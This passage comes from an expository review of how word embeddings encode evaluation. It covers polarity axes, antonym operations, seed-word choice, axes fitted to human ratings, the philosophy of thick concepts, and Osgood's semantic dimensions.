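If a word's polarity is 0.3, subtracting u_p once brings it to 0 and subtracting it twice brings it to −0.3. The other coordinates don't change. The spectrum comes from adding x times u_p to the word, so x = −2 gives the antonym, x = −1 the neutral word, and x = 0 the word itself. Values of x above 0 give stronger words on the same side. The paper's examples include *love* as the antonym of *hate*, the spectrum *hate*, *dislike*, *like*, *love*, and *oleaginous* as a neutral word for *greasy*. Calling *oleaginous* neutral is debatable, since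 English speakers also use it to criticize flatterers.

An earlier method by Yih, Zweig and Platt treated an antonym as the inverse of a word's whole vector. Rothe and Schütze object that an antonym inverts only part of the word's meaning. The opposite of *hate*, for example, is still a verb about feelings.

The antonym operation doesn't require knowing whether a word expresses praise or blame. It is a reflection, of the kind Ishibashi and colleagues used, in a mirror that passes through the origin at right angles to the polarity axis. But they found no antonyms with a single mirror.

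One likely reason is that flipping one coordinate out of 300 hardly moves a word. For a vector of length 1 whose polarity coordinate is p, the cosine between the original and flipped versions is 1 − 2p². If p is 0.2, the cosine is 0.92. Few words have a neighbour that close, so the nearest word would usually be the start word itself.

When making spectra, Rothe and Schütze dealt with this by multiplying the polarity coordinate by 30. The same flip then gives a cosine of about −0.95 with the start word, so the search no longer returns that word. But polarity now outweighs everything else, so the search could return a word on any subject if it has the right polarity. They therefore discarded words whose cosine with the start word, measured on the other coordinates alone, was below 0.4. That threshold is loose, which weakens the claim that the rest of the meaning stays fixed.

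The formulas also assume that zero is neutral, which training does not guarantee. Training uses only the differences between words, so moving every word up the axis by the same amount would not change the objective. Rothe and Schütze hypothesize that neutral words lie near zero. If neutral words actually lay at 0.1, the "neutral version" of every word would be slightly negative.

### What the spectra contain

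Rothe and Schütze made spectra for some words that they chose by hand, using vectors trained on news and on Twitter:

| Corpus | Spectrum, from negative to positive |
|---|---|
| News | *hypocrite, politician, legislator, businessman, reformer, statesman, thinker* |
| Twitter | *corrupt, coward, politician, journalist, citizen, musician, representative* |
| News | *fall, winter, summer, spring, autumn* |
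| News | *drunks, booze, liquor, lager, beer, beers, wine, beverages, wines, tastings* |

They conclude that results depend heavily on the corpus and that Twitter's spectrum indicates a more negative view of politicians. That fits what static embeddings measure, since any disapproving word the method finds for a politician will depend on who wrote the text.

Most of these steps fail, though, because they change more than the attitude. *Statesman* is a reasonable word of praise for a politician, but *musician* names a different occupation, and *corrupt* isn't a noun. The step from *booze* to *wine* changes the drink as well as the attitude.

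*Fall* and *autumn* name the same season. Rothe and Schütze suggest that *autumn* scores higher because it belongs to a higher register in American English. *Fall* also shares its vector with the verb, which may add negative associations such as breaking. But calling the season "fall" doesn't criticise it. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, distinguish words that evaluate, such as *courageous*, from words that merely have pleasant associations, such as *sunny*. Their evidence suggests that *truly* and *really* often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective. There is no reason to expect a polarity axis trained on positive and negative labels to separate evaluation from association.

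### How well the axis handles opposites

Rothe and Schütze tested the axis more systematically on 2,337 pairs of antonyms and as many pairs of synonyms. Heike Adel and Schütze had drawn the pairs from nearest neighbours in an embedding space, so that closeness alone would not distinguish antonyms from synonyms. For each pair, Rothe and Schütze gave a classifier the distance between the words on the polarity coordinate, on all the other coordinates, and in the whole space.

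| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adel and Schütze (2014) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Rothe and Schütze | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Precision is the share of reported antonyms that are antonyms, recall is the share of real antonyms found, and F1 combines the two. An F1 of 0.66 is easy to beat, because a program that always answered "antonym" would score 0.67 on a balanced set. The new result is much better, and amounts to about 80% of pairs classified correctly if the test portion was balanced. So polarity, together with the other distances, helps to tell near-synonyms from near-opposites.

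Another test used the *Oxford American Writer's Thesaurus*, which prints lists of up to 80 words running from one extreme to its opposite. Rothe and Schütze took 35 of these and asked whether the polarity coordinate put the words in the same order. The mean rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Thesaurus list | Whole list | Split into two parts |
|---|---|---|
| *beautiful* to *ugly* | 0.84 | 0.84 |
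| *absent* to *present* | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| *fat* to *skinny* | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Mean of all lists | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The list from *fat* to *skinny* scores poorly because the words at both ends are unflattering. Approval presumably rises from *fat* to words like *slim* and falls again towards *skinny*, so a scale that only goes from bad to good can't reproduce the list's order. Rothe and Schütze checked this by splitting each list at the point that most improved its score. Choosing the best split would raise the score of almost any list, but *fat* to *skinny* gained 0.54 against an average gain of 0.11, which makes their explanation convincing.

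They also tested whether the method finds the members of a list. They collected the ten nearest neighbours of every word on the list and ranked these candidates by their distance from the start word, ignoring polarity. The mean average precision was 0.48; a score of 1 would require every true member to rank above every other candidate. The results are useful to a thesaurus editor but include many wrong words.

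None of these tests checks whether the antonym or neutral operation returns the right word. The only operation tested this way swaps the part-of-speech coordinates, for questions such as "*predict* is to *prediction* as *symbolize* is to what?". It was right 44.3% of the time, against 25.6% for ordinary vector arithmetic. Changing a chosen part of a vector and keeping the rest fixed can therefore beat an offset, but whether it does so for polarity is unknown.

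### Courageous, reckless, cowardly

Even a perfect score on antonyms would not settle the matter, because an antonym is usually the wrong answer for an evaluative shift. The opposite of *courageous* is *cowardly*. The word that keeps the description and changes the judgment is *reckless*. In a hand-built space with one coordinate for taking risks and one for evaluation, the three words would look like this:

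| | risk-taking | evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| *courageous* | 1 | 1 |
| *reckless* | 1 | −1 |
| *cowardly* | −1 | −1 |

Flipping only the evaluation of *courageous* gives (1, −1), which is *reckless*. Reaching *cowardly* requires flipping both coordinates. The antonym operation is based on the hypothesis that antonyms differ mainly in polarity, which does not hold for *courageous* and *cowardly*. A test that rewards antonyms would count *reckless* as a mistake.

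*Hate* and *love* have the same problem, because they are different feelings rather than two opinions of one feeling. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*. Calling someone an undocumented immigrant makes the same factual claim as calling them an illegal alien, whereas "the café is great" and "the café is terrible" can't both be true.

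### Can anyone hold the description fixed?

The table gives *courageous* and *reckless* the same description, but many philosophers would dispute that the two words share one. They use *thick* for concepts such as *courageous*, *cruel* and *rude*, which both describe and evaluate, and *thin* for concepts such as *good* and *wrong*, which evaluate but describe little or nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams first used the term "thick concept" in 1985, but R. M. Hare had already distinguished the two kinds of word in 1952.

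Hare thought that one could separate a word's evaluation from its description. People who reject the contempt in an ethnic slur can use a neutral name for the same group. Few thick words have such a neutral counterpart, but Hare held that one is always possible. A speaker could say "rude" in a special tone, or put it in scare quotes, and mean only the description.

John McDowell replied in 1981 that outsiders to a community's values cannot know how its members would apply a word like *chaste* to new cases unless they can at least imagine seeing things as the members do. If a neutral description settled which behaviour counts as chaste, someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could apply it correctly to new cases just by learning the description, which McDowell found deeply implausible.

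Philosophers who think the two sides are inseparable often build on this argument. They hold that *cruel* is a single evaluative concept, not *bad* plus a description. Roberts (2011) aims to clarify this view in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. Shapelessness is the idea that the things an evaluative word groups together share no neutral pattern. For example, there are many ways of being cruel, and it is hard to say what they have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

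Separabilists have a good answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out in detail. They can agree that no neutral description picks out exactly the chaste or courageous acts, and still separate the concept into descriptive and evaluative parts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act roughly as one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. An outsider couldn't apply this analysis without knowing which goals are good, but its parts are distinct and the evaluative ones are thin.

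Simon Blackburn adds a practical argument for separation. Critics of men who call adult women "cute" need to distinguish the childlike, unthreatening manner the word describes from the admiration it expresses. Inseparabilists can reply that a fused concept may still imply something general about a person's manner, and that a critic can deny that any such manner deserves admiration. That reply seems adequate, so the need to criticise thick concepts doesn't settle whether description and evaluation can be separated.

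The philosophers weren't writing about embeddings, but their positions have different consequences for u − 2u_p. If Hare is right, the operation has a definite target, and any failure comes from the vectors, the lexicon or a gap in the vocabulary.

On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, reversing only the overall judgment in *courageous* gives a word for acts that are bad because the agent takes a risk for goods that outweigh it, and hardly anyone needs such a word. To get *reckless*, the judgment inside the description must change too, because the goods must be worth less than the risk. An operation that holds the description fixed would not make that change. Evaluation could therefore be separable from description in principle and still need more than one coordinate.

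If the inseparabilists are right, removing the polarity from *cruel* doesn't leave a neutral description, because the other coordinates are partly evaluative too. The operation might still return a useful word, since vectors reflect how people use words, and usage can be regular even when a concept can't be split into description and evaluation. But we would have no reason to expect the new word to describe the same acts as *cruel*.

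Success wouldn't refute McDowell either. Embeddings are trained on text by people who mostly share the values behind their words, so even the coordinates labelled as non-evaluative may encode those values. This makes embeddings very different from McDowell's outsider, who doesn't share the values.

### Evidence from how people use thick words

Thick words can also praise in one context and criticize in another. *Frugal* is usually a compliment, but Blackburn points out that it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show that the evaluation lies outside the word's meaning. Either way, a static embedding has a single vector for *frugal* that averages over its uses, so the antonym operation would give the same result for a frugal host and a frugal student.

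To test whether a thick word's evaluation is part of its meaning, researchers can have a speaker use the word and then take the evaluation back. "It was cruel, but not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction, which suggests that badness is part of what *cruel* means. Willemsen and Reuter ran experiments of this type in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* and found that people could cancel the evaluation of positive thick words but not of negative ones. They attributed the difference to the social norms for praising and blaming, not to two different kinds of meaning.

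The asymmetry still fits poorly with a reflection, which treats praise and blame as equal and opposite. If blame is harder to remove from a word than praise, turning *thrifty* into *stingy* may be a different task from turning *stingy* into *thrifty*, and a test should score the two directions separately.

*An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) found that a word's valence and its patterns of co-occurrence in large corpora both predicted how easily people could cancel its evaluation. This gives some support to the idea that embeddings, which are learned from co-occurrence, contain information about how description and evaluation combine, but it doesn't show that this information lies along one direction.

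### Loaded names for the same thing

Few researchers have tested embeddings on words that name the same thing but express different judgments of it. No published test seems to add a praise-to-blame offset to a long list of words like *thrifty* and score the results. The study by Webson and colleagues comes closest, using pairs of political terms such as *estate tax* and *death tax*, two names for the same tax.

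They trained word2vec on speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011 and on partisan news articles. Neural networks then produced two new vectors for each term, one meant to keep denotation (what the term refers to) and lose connotation, and the other meant to do the reverse. For the speeches, the bill or policy topic under debate served as a proxy for denotation, and the speaker's party as a proxy for connotation. Another network had to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones, which stopped the system from discarding everything except topic and party.

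Two names for the same thing should move closer together in the denotation space and further apart in the connotation space. These are the cosines for the version trained with policy topics:

| Pair | Original | Denotation | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *estate tax* / *death tax* | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| *public option* / *government-run* | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| *foreign trade* / *international trade* | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
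| *capitalism* / *free market* | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| *undocumented workers* / *illegal aliens* | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The two tax terms move almost exactly as intended. The pair in the paper's title moves the wrong way in both spaces, although it moves the right way in the three other versions that Webson and colleagues trained. When they trained on the speeches without topic labels, all 13 pairs they could test moved apart in connotation, but only 5 kept or increased their similarity in denotation.

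Party is only a rough substitute for approval. It works for *death tax* because opponents of the tax mostly belong to one party, but it wouldn't capture the difference in approval between *thrifty* and *stingy*, which members of both parties presumably use in the same way. The method also learns a whole transformation instead of adding or flipping a direction, so it isn't vector arithmetic.

Webson and colleagues first tried to remove party information using a shallow classifier, but a deeper classifier could then recover the party as well as if they had removed nothing. If approval behaves like party, a simpler method such as setting one polarity coordinate to zero would leave much of the judgment in place, and the "neutral version" of a word would be neutral only along that axis.

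Removing more can also make search results less relevant. Webson and colleagues tested the vectors trained on news in a search engine. With the original vectors, 57% of the documents returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. The denotation vectors brought the mix close to balance. But in a sample of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten fell from 78% to 37%. Webson and colleagues had no denotation labels for the news articles, and they expect real labels would recover some of the loss.

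## How closely does a good–bad axis agree with human ratings?

Using an embedding to place words on a scale from bad to good is easier than using it to turn *thrifty* into *stingy*, because it only requires a number for each word. These numbers can be compared with valence ratings that psychologists have collected for thousands of English words. With well-chosen seed words, the two agree fairly well across a large vocabulary, but the score of any one word is much less reliable.

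### Building the scale

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, use a simple recipe:

1. Choose seed words for the two ends, such as *good*, *lovely* and *excellent* against *bad*, *horrible* and *poor*.
2. Average the vectors at each end and subtract: axis = mean of the positive words − mean of the negative words.
3. Score any other word w by its cosine with the axis.

As with the average offset of analogy pairs, the pairing doesn't matter, so the result is the same whether *lovely* is paired with *horrible* or with *poor*. Some researchers don't divide by the length of the word's vector in step 3, which gives more extreme scores to words with longer vectors.

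The same method can build axes from other pairs of opposites. An and colleagues built 732 axes from antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, after asking crowdworkers to confirm that the words in each pair were opposites. The cosine between two of these axes had an average absolute value of 0.062, not much more than the 0.046 expected for random directions in 300 dimensions, so most pairs of opposites differ along largely unrelated directions.

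An and colleagues built the good–bad axis from ten seed words at each end, using vectors trained on Google News. They compared its scores with the General Inquirer, a sentiment dictionary, and with human ratings of valence. A word from the dictionary's positive list scored above a word from its negative list 92.2% of the time. The rank correlation with the human ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.48. Tau is the share of word pairs that two scales put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the axis and the raters put about 74% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Both results were slightly better than those of DENSIFIER (91.0% and 0.46), which learns a rotation of the whole space.

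The 74% matters more for praise and blame, because the higher figure comes from comparing clearly positive words with clearly negative ones, such as *delightful* and *disgusting*, which people can easily tell apart. When An and colleagues added neutral words and sorted the vocabulary into three classes, the F1 score was only 61.0 out of 100, even though the program was given the share of words in each class.

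### Why subtract the opposite?

It might seem simpler to score words by their similarity to *good* and forget about *bad*. But much of the vector for *good* has nothing to do with approval. Suppose a hand-built space has one coordinate for how much a word belongs to everyday talk about opinions, and another for evaluation:

| | opinion talk | evaluation | cosine with *good* | cosine with *good* − *bad* |
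|---|---|---|---|---|
| *good* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| *bad* | 3 | −1 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| *awful* | 3 | −1 | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| *sunrise* | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |

*Awful* is much closer to *good* than *sunrise* is, because people use both *awful* and *good* to give opinions. Subtracting *bad* from *good* cancels the first coordinate and puts the words on the correct sides of the axis. Since w · (*good* − *bad*) = w · *good* − w · *bad*, anything that makes a word equally similar to *good* and *bad* cancels out.

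*Semantic Projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, preprint 2018, journal article 2022) tested how much this matters. Grand and colleagues matched nine categories, including animals, clothing, cities and professions, with features such as size, danger, cost and valence. Each feature's axis had three seed words at each end, so the size axis ran from *small*, *little* and *tiny* to *large*, *big* and *huge*. For each combination of category and feature, 25 people rated every item on a slider with the same words at its ends. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed, such as the temperature of cities, and kept 52.

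Across those 52, the median correlation between the axis and the average human rating was 0.47. It fell to 0.18 with only the seed words for "more" of a feature, and to 0 with only those for "less". Measuring each item's distance from either end did even worse.

Correlations varied widely around the median. The correlation was 0.94 for the gender of first names but −0.15 for the cost of cities, where the axis tended slightly to reverse the human order. People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any axis can do. Grand and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each result by the agreement among raters, which raised the median correlation to 0.61. The median share of item pairs in the right order was 65%, or 90% of the ceiling after the same adjustment. The 90% figure overstates how well the method works, because guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The axis scored 15 points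 above chance and the raters 23, so about two-thirds is a fairer figure.

Extreme items account for some of the agreement. In the 31 combinations with significant results, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50. Agreement among the raters fell by about as much, so people also have trouble rating items near the middle of a scale.

### Good seeds and bad seeds

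The choice of seed words affects the result more than most other decisions do. An and colleagues took ten positive and ten negative words, built an axis from each of the 100 possible pairs, and repeated the test of telling positive words from negative ones:

| Seed words | Positive word above negative word |
|---|---|
| *good* and *bad* | 92.4% |
| All ten positive and all ten negative words | 92.2% |
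| One pair, average over 100 pairs | 78.2% |
| One pair plus the ten nearest neighbours of each word, average | 80.6% |
| Most extreme words in ANEW, a rating lexicon | 77.8% |
| Most extreme words in LabMT, another rating lexicon | 67.5% |
| *happy* and *evil* | 67.2% |

*Happy* and *evil* are both strongly evaluative, but they aren't opposites, so the difference between their vectors probably contains a lot about feelings and morality that is unrelated to evaluation. *Good* and *bad* share almost everything except the evaluation, so one well-matched pair did as well as twenty words. The poor results for the lexicons are more surprising, because their extreme words are the ones people rate most positive and most negative. But a word can be extremely pleasant and still be a poor seed if most of its vector encodes something else.

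Adding nearest neighbours helped a little on average, but it can bring in the wrong meaning. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of an axis from *green* to *experienced*, where the neighbours of *green* include *red*, not *inexperienced*.

Researchers who study social attitudes have often been casual about choosing seeds. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier research, and the reasons for choosing the words were often unclear. One list of unpleasant words included *cancer*, *poverty* and *divorce*, which may be more common in writing about some groups than about others. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, so anyone measuring with it would mistake a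 prejudice built into the list for a finding.

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and measured how close the words for women were to an average of unpleasant words. They repeated this with six published lists of words for women. The difference between the genres was large with some lists and not significant with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

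An axis is also less reliable when its two seed sets are similar. Antoniak and Mimno generated random pairs of sets and found that the more similar the two sets were, the less of the variation between them a single direction could explain (a correlation of −0.67). This is a particular concern for evaluative words, because the vectors for opposites such as *good* and *bad* tend to be close together. The difference between two close vectors is short, so more of it comes from quirks of the individual words.

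### How many seed words are enough?

Averaging n seed words shrinks their individual quirks in proportion to 1/√n, just as it does for analogy offsets. About 32% of a quirk remains with ten words, 14% with 50 and 11% with 80, so most of the benefit should come from the first 50 or so.

A test on language models is consistent with this. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built scales for valence, arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to in control) so that a robot's face could show the emotion of the text a language model is writing. A language model has one fixed output vector for each word or word piece it can produce, so these vectors can be averaged and subtracted like static word embeddings. As seeds, the researchers used the most extreme words from a lexicon of human ratings, varying the number at each end from 10 to 80. In six language models, agreement with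 the ratings of other words was unstable with few seeds, improved as the number grew, and levelled off near 50 per end.

With 50 seeds at each end, the rank correlation for valence was between 0.76 and 0.84. That is high, but the test used only 300 words, sorted by the dimension that stood out most in each, so it may have contained fewer middling words than an ordinary vocabulary. The result also doesn't show that lexicon seeds work well in general, since they did badly in SemAxis. And an axis built from a hundred words that people rated as extreme already contains a good deal of information from the ratings.

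More seeds can't remove a bias that they all share, such as slang among the negative words. The checks that researchers have developed for seed lists have the same limitation, because they measure whether the seeds agree with one another:

- Lucy and colleagues leave out one seed at a time and check whether it falls on the correct side of an axis made from the rest. They built their lists from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, with about ten adjectives at each end. With GloVe vectors, only 503 of 723 axes passed, even though the test only required the left-out words to be on the correct side on average. The failures included *east* and *west*.
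- PairDir, a measure that Boutyline and Johnston developed in *Forging Better Axes* (2025), checks how parallel the offsets of the seed pairs are. The documentation for a text-analysis package, text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, quotes their finding that it "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy."
- Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), simulate documents that contain fewer and fewer of the seed words. They then measure how steadily the documents' similarity to the axis changes with the share of seeds.

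The text2map documentation applies PairDir to eight pairs of words for softness and hardness. *Soft* and *hard* score 0.297, while *delicate* and *dense* score −0.004, so the second pair adds almost nothing to the common direction. To replace *delicate*, Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 other words and chose by hand from the 100 best. Choosing by hand was sensible because the highest-scoring word can be a poor opposite. *Vomitous* scored highest of the 100 random words that the text2map example paired with *dense*.

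If the axis is a plain average of differences, shuffling how the seeds are paired would change their PairDir score but not the axis. A low score still deserves attention, but a high one doesn't show that the axis measures evaluation. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing results across alternative seed sets, which takes more work but better shows how much the results depend on the seeds chosen.

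### Fitting the axis to the ratings

If human ratings are the standard, a program could skip the seeds and look for the direction that best reproduces the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, do this for the data that Grand and colleagues collected. If people rate a word's danger as y, its position along the axis f should be a fixed multiple of y plus a constant:

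w · f = c y + b

The program adjusts f, c and b to minimize the sum of the squared errors. It can also add a penalty of 1 − cos(f, d) for each difference d between a pair of seed words. This keeps the fitted axis fairly close to the seed-based ones unless moving it away reduces the squared errors enough to outweigh the penalty. For animals, adding the penalty corrected a size axis that had placed bees and ants far too high.

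The penalty is important because, in most categories, about 40 ratings have to determine a direction with 300 coordinates. These categories contain 50 items each, and some are set aside for testing. Many directions will fit 40 ratings perfectly but be useless for predicting the rating of a new word. This probably explains the method's poor results without a seed axis, which Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) report in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*.

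Neu and colleagues therefore tried to fit the order of the ratings and not their exact values. Whenever people rate word b clearly above word a, their method adds a penalty of

max(0, m − (score of b − score of a))

The penalty is zero once b scores higher than a by at least the margin m, and it grows as b falls short of that. The method uses no seeds. These are the shares of word pairs that each axis put in the same order as the raters:

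| Axis | Both words new | At least one word new |
|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Fitted to the ratings, with help from seeds | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Fitted to the order of the ratings, no seeds | 70.3% | 79.7% |

The first column is the fairer comparison because most pairs in the second include a word whose rating the program used for fitting, which helps the fitted axes but not the seeds. Fitting gains about seven percentage points on new words, and whether the program fits the ratings' values or their order makes almost no difference.

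For valence, the gain from fitting an axis to ratings may be smaller, because *good* and *bad* are such good seeds. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, fitted a valence axis to the ratings of up to 13,915 English words with GloVe vectors. The correlation with the ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. Plisiecki calculated these correlations on the same words used for fitting, but the valence model had only 18 coefficients for thousands of words, so overfitting can't have raised its figure much. If the scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that the axis puts about 76% of word pairs in the right order. The figure for the twenty seed words in SemAxis was about 74%. The comparison is rough because the vectors and test words were different, but thousands of ratings don't seem to work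 much better than a well-chosen list of seeds.

Fitting an axis to human ratings also has drawbacks. If an axis made from *good* and *bad* agrees with the ratings, that is evidence that the text contains people's judgments, because the ratings weren't used to build the axis. With a fitted axis, only agreement on held-out words is evidence of that kind, and it shows that the vectors contain the information, not that *good* minus *bad* points to it. A fitted axis will also copy the raters' prejudices. Erk and Apidianaki accept this for research on how people think about the size or danger of things, because human judgments are what is being studied. They warn that social scientists can't trust crowdsourced ratings in the same way, since the annotators may share the biases under investigation. Researchers studying which traits newspapers admired in 1900 would have even more reason to avoid an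 axis fitted to ratings by people living today.

Ratings aren't always the better standard, either. Neu and colleagues' paper is mainly about why English allows "the frozen lake" but not "the played child", which linguists connect with whether a verb describes a deliberate action and whether the action has a natural endpoint. Axes made from seed words predicted people's judgments of such phrases much better than direct ratings of the verbs did. Part of that advantage came from choosing the seeds to fit those same judgments. The seeds chosen this way for deliberate action included *think*, *you* and *he*, while *intentional* and *volition* didn't help. But the raters had also disagreed a lot about which verbs have an endpoint, perhaps because they saw each verb without a sentence around it.

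### What the score of one word is worth

Plisiecki's valence axis accounts for 53.5% of the variation in the ratings, so the typical error for one word is √(1 − 0.535), or 0.68 of a standard deviation. That is accurate enough to compare the average valence of two long lists, because errors in both directions mostly cancel, but not to compare two words reliably. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the axis puts one word half a standard deviation above another, people would rate them in the same order about 70% of the time. This rises to 85% for a gap of a full standard deviation.

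The axis might agree more closely with human ratings when comparing near-synonyms, since whatever distorts the score of *thrifty* may distort the score of *stingy* in the same direction. No one seems to have measured this agreement for pairs that differ only in evaluation.

Some of these errors come from averaging over a word's senses. *Fine* can describe good weather or mean a parking penalty. To a first approximation, the static vector of a word with two senses is a weighted average of the vectors each sense would have on its own, so its dot product with the axis is the same weighted average of their dot products. Suppose 80% of the uses of *fine* are favourable, with a position of 0.5, and the other 20% are about penalties, with a position of −0.6. The word's position is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.28, which is mildly positive and wrong for both senses. Comparison with human ratings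 may not reveal this error, because people who rate the word on its own also have to pick a sense or settle on something in between.

A word's valence can change even when its sense stays much the same. An and colleagues point out that *soft* is more negative in sports than in descriptions of toy animals, and that *kill* can be much more positive among video game players than in the news. To capture these differences, they take vectors trained on a large general corpus and continue training them on text from one community, which gives *soft* a separate position for each community. Too much training on a small corpus damages the vectors, so they also monitor accuracy on the word2vec analogy questions and stop training when it drops too far.

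Retraining a static embedding doesn't help when a word's valence changes from one sentence to the next, because the word still gets the same score in every sentence. Liu, Huang and colleagues studied such changes using a language model's internal states, which depend on context. They compared identical compliments in sincere and sarcastic settings, and the main positive word scored 0.22 lower in the sarcastic ones on a valence scale from −1 to 1.

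Other errors come from a word's associations. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations were strongly associated with adjectives such as *unhealthy* and *asthmatic*, presumably because doctors and nurses work with sick people. *Nurse* could score lower on a good–bad axis for the same reason, even if no one thinks badly of nurses.

Anyone who needs a particular word's score can at least check how stable it is. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of reliability that apply equally well to good–bad scores: whether a score stays the same when the random numbers used in training change, when the scoring formula changes, and when the chosen words change. If any of these changes moves a score from one side of neutral to the other, the score shouldn't count as evidence about the word. A stable score may still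 be wrong, since *nurse* would probably be close to *unhealthy* every time.

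## Does a good–bad axis isolate one kind of value?

People call a friend, a soup and a translation good in different senses, and an axis made from *good* minus *bad* draws on all of them. *Bribery* should score badly on it because bribery is wrong, but *toothache* should also score badly, though a toothache is painful rather than immoral. Agreement with valence ratings doesn't show whether an axis separates moral wrongness from unpleasantness, because people presumably rate both words as bad.

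### Fifty scales, three dimensions

Psychologists studied how different kinds of goodness go together long before embeddings existed. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, had 100 students rate 20 concepts, including *mother*, *patriot*, *sin* and *fraud*, on 50 seven-point scales such as *honest* to *dishonest*. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for scales rising and falling together. A scale's loading on a dimension is the correlation between the two. These are some of the loadings on the three dimensions they found, which they called evaluation, potency and activity:

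| Scale | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *good* – *bad* | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| *honest* – *dishonest* | 0.85 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| *fragrant* – *foul* | 0.84 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| *tasty* – *distasteful* | 0.77 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| *strong* – *weak* | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| *active* – *passive* | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Evaluation accounted for 33.8% of the total variation in the ratings, potency for 7.6% and activity for 6.2%. Evaluation's share partly reflects the choice of scales, which came from the adjectives that other students thought of first when they heard common nouns. *Good* and *bad* came up more than twice as often as any other adjective, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative.

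Scales for honesty, smell and taste all load almost entirely on evaluation, although these qualities have little in common. One reason may be that frauds and patriots have no literal taste or smell, but people can still use those scales to express approval or disapproval of them. The choice of concepts could matter too. Most people would call a mother good and a fraud bad in nearly every way, so scales for different kinds of goodness will agree about them.

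To check this, Osgood and colleagues gave 40 other students the scales without any concepts. For example, a student circled whichever of *relaxed* and *tense* went better with *sharp*. The loadings on evaluation hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two studies. The correlations were lower for activity (0.68) and potency (0.45).

In a third study, with 76 scales drawn mainly from *Roget's Thesaurus*, they also found differences within evaluation. *Kind* and *grateful* leaned towards weakness, which they called "meek goodness". *Successful* and *important* leaned towards activity ("dynamic goodness"), and *true*, *wise* and *reputable* towards stability ("dependable goodness"). People's ratings therefore share one large evaluative dimension, which contains smaller differences between kinds of goodness.

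### The same overlap in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this structure in language models' embedding matrices, which hold a fixed vector for each word or word piece a model reads. The human ratings came from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as *kind* to *cruel*. About 24 people rated each word on each scale.

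Kozlowski and colleagues kept 301 of the words and 28 of the scales. For each scale, they built an axis from ten pairs of antonyms by scaling each pair's offset to length 1 and then averaging the offsets. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the words' positions on these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Results for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were similar but somewhat weaker.

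When people tended to rate words similarly on two scales, the words also tended to have similar positions on the two matching axes. Across all pairs of scales in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation between the human similarities and the model's was 0.82. This overlap doesn't come only from the 301 words, because the directions of the axes were also related. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the human similarities.

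Principal component analysis reduced the 28 axes to three components that explained 40 to 55% of the variance. If the axes had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 11%. In all three Gemma models, the scale from *bad* to *good* had the highest loading on the first component, so that component again corresponded to evaluation. The second component didn't match potency well. Its main scales were *blank* to *colorful* and *bland* to *savory*, and Kozlowski and colleagues describe it as vibrancy. The third roughly matched activity.

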